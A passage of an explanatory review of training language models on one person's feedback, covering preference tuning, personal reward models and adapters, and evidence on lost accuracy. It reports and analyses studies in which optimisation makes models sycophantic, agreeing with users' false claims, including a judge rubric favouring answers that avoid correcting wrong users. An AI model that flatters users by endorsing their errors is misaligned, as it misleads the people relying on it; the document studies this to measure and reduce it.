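# Training a language model on one person's feedback: effects on accuracy, calibration and range of views

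## What it means to train a model on one person's feedback

Personalisation training adjusts a language model, or the scoring rule that steers it, with data from a single person. A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers normally set the weights by training the network on a very large body of text, then tuning it on many people's judgements about which answers are better. Personalisation training replaces or supplements those judgements with one person's ratings, choices or writing. This is appealing because people want different things from a model. A specialist and a twelve-year-old, for example, rarely want the same explanation.

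### Preference tuning

Preference tuning trains a model to produce the answers that people chose over others. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method before changing it. Developers start with a model that has already been trained on written examples to follow instructions. They generate two answers to a prompt and ask a person which is better. Thousands of these choices make up the training data.

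A choice is only a yes or a no, and the later steps need a score. The Bradley-Terry formula supplies one. It assumes that each answer $y$ carries a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the gap between two rewards fixes the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

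If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that the person prefers either one is 50%. If one response's reward is higher by one, the predicted chance that the person prefers it is 73%, and if it is higher by two, the chance is 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change it.

The reward model is a second network, usually a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. Training adjusts it so that the formula assigns the highest possible probability to the choices people made. It can then score answers that nobody has rated.

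In the last step the language model itself changes. Writing $\pi$ for the tuned model and $\pi_0$ for the starting model, the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for drift. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The optimal model has $\pi(y \mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward higher by one. The tuned model is then about 2.7 times as likely to give that answer as the other with $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut,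 uses this relation to train the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

Li and colleagues prove that when a reward model is trained on everyone's pooled choices, the probability it fits for the first of two answers in the training data equals the share of raters who chose that answer. If 70 of 100 raters choose it, tuning pushes the model towards that answer for everyone, including the 30 who chose the other. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe a subjective question on which 51% of people favour one answer and 49% favour the other. A model that cannot tell its users apart must either disappoint 49% of them every time or disappoint all of them about half the time.

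This argument for personal rewards is strong where people disagree about matters of taste and much weaker elsewhere, as its proponents acknowledge. Li and colleagues accept a single shared preference as a reasonable assumption for factuality and safety, but object to it for things like style. Barreto and colleagues similarly conclude, on statistical grounds, that when all users have the same preferences, a reward model that can tell them apart gains nothing and may need more data to do as well as one that can't.

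### Ways to make the reward personal

The most direct method gives each user a separate reward model, tuned only on that person's choices. The models start from the same pretrained network but share nothing else. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) consider this approach often infeasible, because tuning typically takes thousands of judgements and each model costs money to train and maintain. Most other designs try to work with fewer judgements from each user.

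Li and colleagues' method, P-RLHF, uses one language model for everyone and learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each user, which the model receives with the prompt. In one version, the vector is the sum of a part common to all users and a personal offset fitted to that user's choices. For a new user, the model uses only the common part. Li and colleagues interpret the common part as shared preferences about matters like factuality and safety, but the formula does not restrict the personal offset to style.

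*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for inferring a user's vector from a few of their choices. An encoder network takes these choices and outputs a probability distribution over a latent variable, a set of numbers representing the unobserved traits that explain them. A shared reward model takes the latent variable as an extra input, and the language model can too, so a new user requires no retraining. The spread of the distribution shows how uncertain the inference is, and Poddar and colleagues use it to pick the most informative questions to ask next.

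Another approach writes the reward of user $i$ as a weighted sum of shared reward features:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_j \lambda_i^j\, \phi^j(x,y)$$

Each feature $\phi^j$ scores an answer on some dimension learned from many people's choices, and the weight $\lambda_i^j$ is how much this user cares about it. Barreto and colleagues freeze the features after the shared training, so fitting a new user is a small classification problem that involves learning only the weights. The features have to be learned from many people, because Barreto and colleagues show that with a fixed number of raters their bound on the error never falls to zero, however many examples each rater supplies. Shenfeld and colleagues built a version called PReF, which chooses its questions adaptively and finds the weights from 10 to 20 of the user's answers. It then steers the language model during generation without changing the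 model's own weights. In a test with real people, the steered answers beat GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, also fit a personal weighting of features (20 of them, from a questionnaire of fewer than 100 items) but then fine-tune a separate language model for each user. They draw candidate answers, rank them by the personal reward, train the model on the ranking and repeat. This is about as close as published work comes to literally training a model on one person's feedback. However, the users were ten fantasy characters and eight reader profiles, and GPT-4o made their choices. The experiment shows that the procedure works on very little data, but it is much weaker evidence of what a real person's inconsistent choices would do to a model.

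A per-user adapter personalizes the language model itself by adding a small set of weights trained for one person. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a matrix of weights and adds to it the product of two much thinner matrices, so training adjusts well under 1% as many numbers as the full model contains. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained one such adapter per user on top of a shared 7-billion-parameter model and called the method OPPU. Each adapter was trained on the user's own history, such as past product ratings, paper titles or tweets. It learns to predict what that person would write or pick, without a reward model or ratings of the model's answers.

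OPPU gave the best results on all seven tasks tested, but often by only a small margin over putting some of the user's history in the prompt. In tagging films the way a given user would, accuracy was 48% without personalisation, 60% with the adapter alone, 62% with four items of the user's history in the prompt and no adapter, and just under 65% with both. Different users' adapters also have much in common. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, took 32 directions from other people's adapters, 0.8% of the dimensions available, and found that these accounted for 54% to 68% of the change that a new user's adapter made. The same number of random directions accounted for less than 1%. Their own method scored better than OPPU on all six tasks they ran, while fitting eight numbers per user compared with OPPU's 4.19 million.

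| Method | Learned for one person | Shared by everyone | Does the language model get its own weights for each user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | The tuned reward model | The pretrained network | Only if a developer also tunes a copy against it |
| P-RLHF (Li and colleagues) | An offset vector | Language model and common vector | No |
| Variational preference learning (Poddar and colleagues) | A latent variable, inferred from a few choices | Encoder, reward model, language model | No |
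| PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Weights on reward features | The features and the language model | No |
| FaST (Thonet and colleagues) | Feature weights, then a tuned model | The features and the starting model | Yes |
| OPPU (Tan and colleagues) | A LoRA adapter | The base model | Yes, through the adapter |

### Training compared with context

All of these methods count as personalisation training in a broad sense, because one person's data changes either the weights or the reward. Context personalisation changes neither, and instead adds a user profile, stored memories or past conversations to the model's input.

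Putting a person's feedback in the prompt can have a quite different effect from training a model's weights on it. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that receive a user's earlier choices as part of the prompt. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, so that the choices described a user with the opposite tastes. On average, 85.95% of the predictions that had been correct before the swap stayed the same. The models were using the context, since adding it raised training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%, but they seem to have used the content of the old conversations and mostly missed which answer the person had liked. Wang and colleagues' solution writes each choice into a small set of user-specific weights, and it improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

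Training also depends less on finding the right piece of history than looking it up does. When Tan and colleagues restricted each user's history to its 100 least relevant items, a model that looked up history dropped from 66% to 63% on a citation task, while the adapter stayed at 68%.

Results about personalising a model through its context do not automatically carry over to training. Training may capture what a person tends to approve of more faithfully, which would help the model match their tone but would be harmful if they tend to approve of errors. What the model has learned is also harder to inspect and remove selectively. A user can read and delete a single stored memory, but an adapter spreads their whole history over millions of parameters, and they can only remove all of it at once. However, a profile in the prompt can state a user's politics or profession outright, while a weak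 preference signal in the weights may never become that explicit.

The large consumer assistants personalise their answers through context supplied in the prompt. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about the factual errors such personalisation can cause, calls this the dominant form, citing its low cost and ease of scaling. It gives the memory features of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples. Products launched since then look similar. In January 2026 Google began to let users connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to its assistant (Woodward, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, 2026). Meta's agent Muse lets people name it, give it an avatar and set how it communicates (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Neither source mentions retraining weights for individual users, and as of December 2026 none of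 the big providers appears to have announced a consumer assistant that does so.

Companies that sell models that keep learning mostly sell them to organisations. Engram, a start-up, offers each customer organisation a memory that improves with use. One of its founders, Dan Biderman, complains in the launch release that the way people use today's AI has "almost no effect" on how good it gets. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, he says the hard part is deciding which knowledge to train into the model and which to leave in outside tools. Noeri's *The plural of intelligence* advertises AIs that a company builds from its own data and that keep learning at work. Microsoft's *The signals loop* recommends fine-tuning an application on its users' behaviour, which changes the weights, but for all users together.

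Fewer products are offered to individuals, and their descriptions are vaguer. Personal AI's *CES 2024* (2024) describes a "user-trained" model available since April 2023, but the company also calls it memory-based, which could equally mean a growing store of notes or updated weights. In *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, Hornstein reports on First Person Labs, a young company that thinks models can become more personal than memory features make them. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025) makes the fullest case for continually updating a model's weights for one person, though this is still a proposal. He argues for models that try to emulate their user's values and preferences in order to amplify the person.

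### How little data one person supplies

Cost is one reason for the gap between the research and the products. An adapter with 4.19 million parameters takes up only about 8 megabytes at two bytes per parameter, but a provider would have to train, store and load one for every user. A lack of data is probably the bigger obstacle.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, used two standard collections of individual preferences. PRISM records people's conversations with language models and the answers they liked. They kept 1,287 of its users, with an average of six dialogues each. In Reddit TL;DR, 40 annotators each made about 3,750 choices between two summaries of a post. An ordinary user would not make that many choices, so Cai and colleagues cut the training data to between 50 and 150 per person.

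With so little data per person, personal reward models barely beat impersonal ones. On PRISM, a pooled Bradley-Terry model predicted people's choices correctly 64.4% of the time, compared with 64.3% for variational preference learning and 65.3% for Cai and colleagues' method, which did best. On Reddit TL;DR, with 100 choices per person, the best result was 69.6%, against 67.8% for the pooled model. For the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM users, even a version of Cai and colleagues' method was right only about 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Some of that must be noise, since half of six dialogues is very little to test on.

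Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate personal preference in *Personalized RewardBench* by pairing answers of similar general quality, only one of which met a particular user's stated needs. Gemini-3-Flash got the highest score in any of the three subject areas, 75.94%, without any information about the user. So even on a test built around personal taste, a model can often pick the right answer using general judgement.

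Past writing and behaviour are more plentiful than ratings of a model's responses. Tan and colleagues selected users with long histories, who had on average about 960 past product ratings, though only 56 film tags. But a model trained on what someone wrote, rather than on what they approved of, learns to imitate the person more than to please them.

The scarcity of personal feedback limits what the evidence on harm can show. In most of these systems, the shared part determines nearly all of the model's behavior and the personal part makes only a small correction, so an experiment that finds little damage may have tested only weak personalization. The effects could differ in a model trained for years on one person's every reaction, but hardly anyone has studied such a model.

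We need to determine whether a model trained on one person's feedback becomes less accurate about facts, less calibrated (its confidence no longer matches how often it is right) or less independent in its judgement (its verdict on a claim depends on who asks). We also need to determine whether it shows that person a narrower range of defensible views than they would otherwise have met.

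## How a person's approval becomes the model's behaviour

The case for expecting harm from personalisation training rests on three premises:

1. People sometimes prefer an answer that matches their beliefs to one that is right.
2. Pooling many people's judgements cancels the errors on which those people differ, while training on one person keeps that person's errors.
3. Optimisation amplifies whatever goes with high reward, including things nobody meant to reward.

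If all three premises hold, a model trained on one person's approval should endorse that person's mistakes more often than a model trained on everyone's. Each premise is at least partly true. The size of the harm is much less certain, because it depends on how strongly the person prefers agreement, how much other people differ from them, and how strongly the developer optimises for their approval. Nobody appears to have measured all of these in a model trained on one real person's feedback. The available evidence addresses one premise at a time and comes mostly from pooled feedback, AI judges, or models that researchers had instructed to be agreeable.

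### Do people prefer agreement to accuracy?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from Meta, looked for a preference for agreement in three public collections of the choices that developers train on. An AI judge rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also assessed whether the user's claim deserved agreement, since confirming a true claim is simply helpful. The "gap" below is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

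| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Tie | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Gap in unwarranted agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers picking the more helpful answer | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website comparing two models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

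People leaned towards agreeable answers, but often where agreement was warranted. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the gap was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The last column bears more directly on the first premise, and its largest figure is 2.3 points.

Some results differed greatly from the averages, depending on the dataset and the user's attitude. When users made false claims about morals or other people, the preferred answers were 23.4 points more agreeable in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 points more agreeable in HH-RLHF and slightly less agreeable in Community Alignment. When users made a false claim but invited criticism, the preferred answers were 3.5 points less agreeable in Chatbot Arena but still somewhat more agreeable in the other two datasets.

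These measurements are rough. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried three AI judges, and any two of them picked the same answer as more agreeable only 54% to 61% of the time. But the gap was positive in every dataset with all three judges, so its direction seems reliable. An earlier analysis of HH-RLHF by Sharma and others also found that people tended to prefer responses that matched their beliefs.

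These figures are averages over many people, which is the bigger limitation for personalisation. A gap of two points could mean that everyone has a slight weakness for unwarranted agreement, or equally that most people have none and a few have a lot. In the second case, the personal models trained on those few people's feedback would go wrong.

Experiments with live users show a clearer preference for agreeable models, though not quite a preference for wrong answers. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used system prompts (standing instructions to a model) to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one that put accuracy first, two that were sycophantic to different degrees, and a default version with no special instructions. They asked each version factual questions, then had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up right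 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. Without pressure, all four did about equally well on a general knowledge test.

The 200 people who discussed policy questions with these models liked the accuracy-first version least. On five-point scales, they rated their satisfaction with it 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the default version, and their trust in it 3.73, compared with 4.26. However, they were discussing topics such as a four-day working week, where there is no correct answer to reject. The instructions may have changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the two.

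Ratings did not differ significantly between the default version and either sycophantic one. If approval levels off like this, a user's ratings may do little to make an already agreeable model more agreeable, though they might still stop a developer from making it less so.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), each of 500 participants described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the affirming one. These participants tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

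So the first premise holds in a modest form. Many people reward a model for making them feel understood, and agreeing with them is an easy way to do that. There is less evidence that they reward false statements as such. Training that uses only a person's choices can't distinguish between these motives, so it will reinforce agreement in either case.

### What pooling cancels and what it leaves in

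In that experiment, 45% of participants chose a model that did not affirm them. The second premise depends on such differences between participants, because pooling can only cancel errors that point in different directions.

Momentary errors, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, average out over enough ratings, whether the ratings come from one person or a thousand. A lasting personal bias, such as a dislike of being corrected, averages out only across people with different biases, and a bias that nearly everyone shares doesn't average out.

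Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the algebra for this. They are concerned with raters whose judgement shifts under stressful working conditions, but the same reasoning covers any systematic leaning. If a fraction $f$ of the ratings carry a leaning that raises the chance of choosing one kind of answer by $\delta$, the pooled probability becomes

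$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

Collecting more ratings of the same sort leaves $f\delta$ unchanged. In one of their hypothetical cases, 20% of ratings ($f = 0.2$) carry a leaning of 15 percentage points ($\delta = 0.15$). A choice that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47, and the fitted reward gap between the two answers is about 0.12. If the system trains only on ratings from a person with that leaning, $f$ is 1, the split becomes 65–35, and the reward gap is about 0.62, roughly five times as large.

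Pooling feedback also changes what a model can learn from users' preference for agreement. Suppose some users believe muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and others know that it doesn't. If each group prefers answers that match its belief, the pooled data don't consistently support the claim. But both groups reward agreement, so the model still learns to agree with whoever is asking. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) argues that a reward model can learn to favour agreement even when its data cover both sides of an issue.

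A model trained on one user's feedback could learn either to agree with that person or to say that muscle turns into fat, and the data may not distinguish the two. Every choice that rewards agreement also rewards the false claim. A model that learned to make the claim itself could repeat it even when the user asked about the subject without hinting at an opinion.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers, which would be another reason why one person's feedback could be worse. A writer who has a misconception will still have it when rating the answers, whereas an outside rater may not share it. In personalisation training, the same person almost always writes the prompts and rates the answers. The conjecture is plausible, but they did not test it. A proper test would have the writers and some outsiders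 rate the same pairs of answers. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, and their 23-point gap on false moral and interpersonal claims is suggestive, but there are no matching outside ratings to compare it with.

The pooled model is itself an imperfect standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. In two datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency tended in a particular direction rather than varying randomly. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This somewhat weakens the second premise, since pooling cancels less of the inconsistency than one might hope. It does little to support training on one person, who may be one of the inconsistent raters.

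One person also supplies few ratings, so even momentary slips may not average out. For example, a user who prefers being corrected might still pick the agreeing answer 27% of the time. If only five of their ratings compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, there is about a 12% chance that most of the five favour agreement, and the system would learn the opposite of what the user prefers. Methods that start from a shared reward and learn a small personal offset reduce this risk, because a few ratings can't move the offset far.

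### How optimisation amplifies a preference

Shapira and colleagues work out what happens when a model optimises a reward $r$ that slightly favours agreement. They use the RLHF optimum described earlier, but their $\beta$ is one divided by the penalty weight previously called $\beta$, so a larger value now means stronger optimisation. Tuning multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and divides it by $Z$, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's answers.

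Now take a prompt in which the user states something false. Let $A$ be 1 for an answer that endorses the claim and 0 for one that corrects it. The tuned model's chance of agreeing is the starting model's average of $A\,e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the original chance of agreeing gives their first theorem:

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

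Agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing answers tend to have above-average weights $e^{\beta r}$ among the answers the starting model would have given. The reward model doesn't need to represent agreement as such. If a user likes warm answers, and warm answers agree more often, agreement will rise.

Because $A$ takes only two values, the same result has a more useful form. Let $p$ be the starting model's chance of agreeing, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average weights of its agreeing and correcting answers:

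$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.21 when the starting model agrees 30% of the time and about 0.02 when it agrees 2% of the time. A model that almost always gives the right answer produces very few agreeing answers for optimisation to promote, so the shift is small.

Their second theorem shows that when $\beta$ is small, only average rewards matter, so agreement rises if agreeing answers have the higher average. Under stronger optimisation, a few very highly rewarded answers can dominate because weights grow exponentially with reward. Suppose every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while nine corrections in ten earn 0 and the tenth earns 3. Corrections average only 0.3, so a small $\beta$ increases agreement. At $\beta = 1$, the average weight is 2.7 for agreeing answers and 2.9 for corrections, so agreement falls. A user who usually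 prefers agreement but rates an occasional correction very highly could therefore end up with a model that corrects them more. The reverse could happen to a user who usually prefers being corrected but rates occasional flattery very highly.

The theorems also relate the reward to how a person chooses between an answer that agrees with them and one that corrects them. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the average reward gap over all such pairs equals the average log-odds that they choose the agreeing answer (the logarithm of the chance that they do divided by the chance that they don't). This average can be negative even for someone who picks the agreeing answer most of the time, if there are a few pairs where they are very unlikely to pick it. The choices of a mixture of people with different tastes generally won't follow the formula exactly. For that case, Shapira and colleagues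 prove the weaker result that the reward still favours agreement if the bias in people's choices is large enough compared with the error of the fit.

### A worked example

Suppose that, for a particular false claim, all agreeing answers earn the same reward and all correcting answers earn the same reward. Call the difference $\Delta$, positive if the reward favours agreement. The formula above then simplifies to

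$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}$$

which just says that training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{\beta\Delta}$. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, the odds are 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. With $\beta = 1$ and a user whose gap is +1, the odds become 0.43 × 2.72 = 1.17, which is a probability of 54%.

If three of ten users prefer agreement, with a gap of +1 each, and seven prefer correction, with a gap of −1 each, the average gap is −0.4. The last column shows the same cases under stronger optimisation.

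| Whose feedback | Reward gap | Agreement before training | After, $\beta = 1$ | After, $\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user who likes agreement | +1 | 30% | 54% | 90% |
| The pool of ten | −0.4 | 30% | 22% | 11% |
| One user who likes correction | −1 | 30% | 14% | 2% |
| One user who likes agreement, with a model that is nearly sure | +1 | 2% | 5% | 29% |

Personal training makes the model worse for the three users who like agreement and better for the seven who don't. At $\beta = 1$, the average rate of agreement with the false claim across all ten users is 26% for personal models, compared with 22% for the pooled model. The average increase is small, but the harm falls entirely on the three users who are least inclined to object. An evaluation that reported only the average could easily miss this.

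The bottom row is somewhat reassuring about well-established facts, but only if optimisation is mild. At $\beta = 3$ the nearly sure model agrees 29% of the time. At $\beta = 10$, equivalent to a penalty weight of 0.1, it would agree more than 99% of the time. Real training would probably stop well short of this idealised optimum, but a starting model's confidence only slows the drift and does not limit how far it can go.

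Averaging the gaps is a simplification. A pooled Bradley-Terry fit matches the share of people who choose each answer, so it averages probabilities and then takes the log-odds. This makes little difference here, where the fitted gap is −0.37 instead of −0.4 and the pooled model agrees 23% of the time. It can matter more when a few people feel strongly. If nine users have a gap of +0.5 and the tenth has a gap of −6, the average gap is −0.15, which would reduce agreement. But in a pooled fit, the tenth user's strong objection counts as little more than one vote. With 56% of choices favouring the agreeing answer, the fitted gap would be +0.24 and agreement would rise from 30% to 35%.

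Pooling also loses its advantage when all users make the same mistake. If all ten have a gap of +1, the pooled model agrees 54% of the time, the same as each personal model. There may therefore be little reason to expect a personal model to be worse than a pooled one on widespread misconceptions.

### What happens when models are trained

The theorems apply to a perfect optimiser with unlimited data, and real reward models and real training may behave differently. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models, trained on pooled human choices, on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The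 proportion was similar for three reward models of quite different sizes.

On the remaining prompts, which were the majority, the reward favoured correction. Optimising for this reward should therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others. The test of this used best-of-$N$ selection, which keeps the highest-reward answer from $N$ drafts by the model. Selection doesn't change the model's weights, but it amplifies a preference in much the same way as training. In the extreme case where every agreeing answer outscores every correction, a model that agrees 30% of the time would agree 76% of the time with best-of-four selection, because it would agree unless all four drafts were corrections.

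As the theory predicts, sycophancy rose with $N$ on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, was also more sycophantic overall than the version it started from. However, the two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different verdicts, so some of the measured reward gap could come from an encouraging tone rather than from agreement. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would in theory prevent the increase in sycophancy. OpenAI gave a broadly similar explanation for its over-agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025, blaming too much weight on short-term feedback.

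None of these reward models was trained on one person's feedback, but the test would be easy to repeat on ones that were. Researchers could use each user's reward model to score answers that agree with the same set of false claims and answers that correct them. Higher scores for the agreeing answers would show which users are at risk before anyone trained a model on their feedback.

The second study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues comes somewhat closer to training on a single taste. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, each on scores from an AI judge whose rubric stressed one value, such as supportiveness or empathy, or its opposite. Such a judge resembles a user with one strong and perfectly consistent preference. The rubrics never mentioned sycophancy, but some came close to requiring it. Under the social harmony rubric, the judge had to favour answers that "avoid contentious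 corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on rubrics that stressed a value agreed inappropriately on an average of 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. For all 20 values, the rubric stressing the value produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at six percentage points.

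This is good evidence that training can turn a pleasant-sounding preference into unwarranted agreement, but the effect is small. The rise from 37.9% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 1.09. In the worked example, this corresponds to a $\beta\Delta$ of about 0.08, a twelfth of the value that raised agreement from 30% to 54%. The comparison is crude because it treats thousands of different prompts as one, but it suggests that the worked example exaggerates the effect of a short training run on a small model. In the same paper, putting a matching user profile in the prompt (context personalisation) had a larger effect, about seven points.

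The training effect could be larger or smaller for a real user. It could be larger because the difference between the two sets of rubrics was still growing when training stopped, from 1.1 points after 250 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. But the effect could also be smaller, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected the 20 values most likely to produce sycophancy. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions, and stressing clinical precision or realistic expectations reduced inappropriate agreement. The effect of personal training probably also depends on what the person values, and a user who consistently rewards precision may well end up with a more accurate model than the pooled one.

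## Accuracy: what personalisation does to facts and reasoning

Training on a user's feedback can change how often a model is right, even if the user cares only about tone or length. Training on a narrow set of examples can cause forgetting, in which the model loses abilities it already had, whatever the user's tastes. A preference about style can also disrupt reasoning, because language models do much of their reasoning in the text they write, and a model trained to be brief may leave out steps it needs. Finally, a model can adjust its answers to fit what it knows about the user, for instance by repeating a wrong date that the user once mentioned.

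Only a change to the weights can cause forgetting. The other two problems can also arise when a model is personalised through its prompt alone. Nearly all the experiments on these two problems put the preference or the history in the prompt, so those experiments are weaker evidence about training.

### The personalisation tax

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, use the term "personalisation tax" for the general abilities a model loses when developers fit it to individuals. They compared eight methods of predicting individual preferences on three datasets, and measured the tax for one method, which trains a separate reward model for each user. They took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, tuned it on individual users' choices, and compared its RewardBench scores before and after.

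RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives a clearly better answer a higher score than a worse one. On two of the datasets, tuning improved the model's predictions of users' choices but lowered its RewardBench scores for safety and reasoning by up to 20%.

| Dataset | Users | Items on which anyone disagreed | Items on which at least 30% opposed the majority | Safety and reasoning scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
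| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated people with opposed tastes | 100% | 98% | Fell substantially |
| Personal-LLM | 8 existing reward models standing in for people | 87% | 16% | Fell substantially |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 human annotators | 49% | 27% | Largely stable |

Personalisation did no harm on Reddit TL;DR, the only one of the three datasets with real people, but its five annotators also agreed with each other a good deal. A majority vote predicts each one's choices 81% to 87% of the time, and Dong and colleagues think this left little for a personal reward model to learn. With only three datasets, we can't tell whether the lack of harm came from the annotators' agreement or from their being human. The simulated users in the other two datasets were also perfectly consistent, which no person is, and all three datasets have thousands of choices per user.

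Forgetting doesn't explain the pattern very well. If narrow data alone weakened reasoning, the loss should have appeared with TL;DR, whose Reddit summaries cover the narrowest subject matter of the three datasets. The content of the preferences probably matters too. The simulated users in P-SOUPS differ in how much expertise, detail and friendliness they want. A reward model that has learned to favour short, elementary answers could well give a careful proof a low score, though this explanation is untested.

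The experiment also tested reward models, not chat models. A damaged reward model does harm only when a developer tunes a chat model against it, and the chat model's existing knowledge and the penalty for drifting from the original model both slow that harm. Despite their damage, the same personal reward models served users with unusual tastes better than a pooled one did.

Trained chat models have shown much smaller losses. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), reinforcement learning on personalised tasks changed Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by no more than 0.06 points. The smaller Gemma-2B lost between 0.35 and 0.60 points. So personalisation training need not cause much forgetting. However, a multiple-choice exam can miss errors that appear when a model writes freely, as the warmth experiment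 below shows.

### Training on what one person has read or said

*From Retrieval to Weights* (Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to literal personalisation training, with real people's data and a test of factual knowledge. Participants shared their Google search histories, and the researchers downloaded the pages each had visited. They then trained a separate adapter for each of 150 people on that person's pages, using a variant of LoRA and the very small model Qwen3-0.6B. They tested the models on 36 multiple-choice knowledge questions that the participants had also answered.

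Each adapter learned something specific to its person. On average, it gave each piece of text about 11% more probability when the text came from unseen pages of that person's history than when it came from other people's pages. The adapters also raised the model's accuracy by about seven points. The base model got 33% of the questions right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

More surprisingly, the adapters did not pick up their participants' mistakes. On questions a participant got wrong, the average probability of the participant's answer fell from 27.4% to 23.0%, a bigger fall than for the other wrong answers.

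This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about training on approval. People don't necessarily believe or like the pages they visit, and most web pages don't contain a given reader's misconceptions. The base model also had so little knowledge that almost any German text might have improved it, whereas a large model would have much less to gain. Training also caused some forgetting. The adapters did no better than chance when Wigbels and colleagues read the answer from the option's letter (A, B, C or D), so the researchers had to compare the probabilities of the options' wording instead. They expected this, because training on running text weakens a model's ability to follow instructions.

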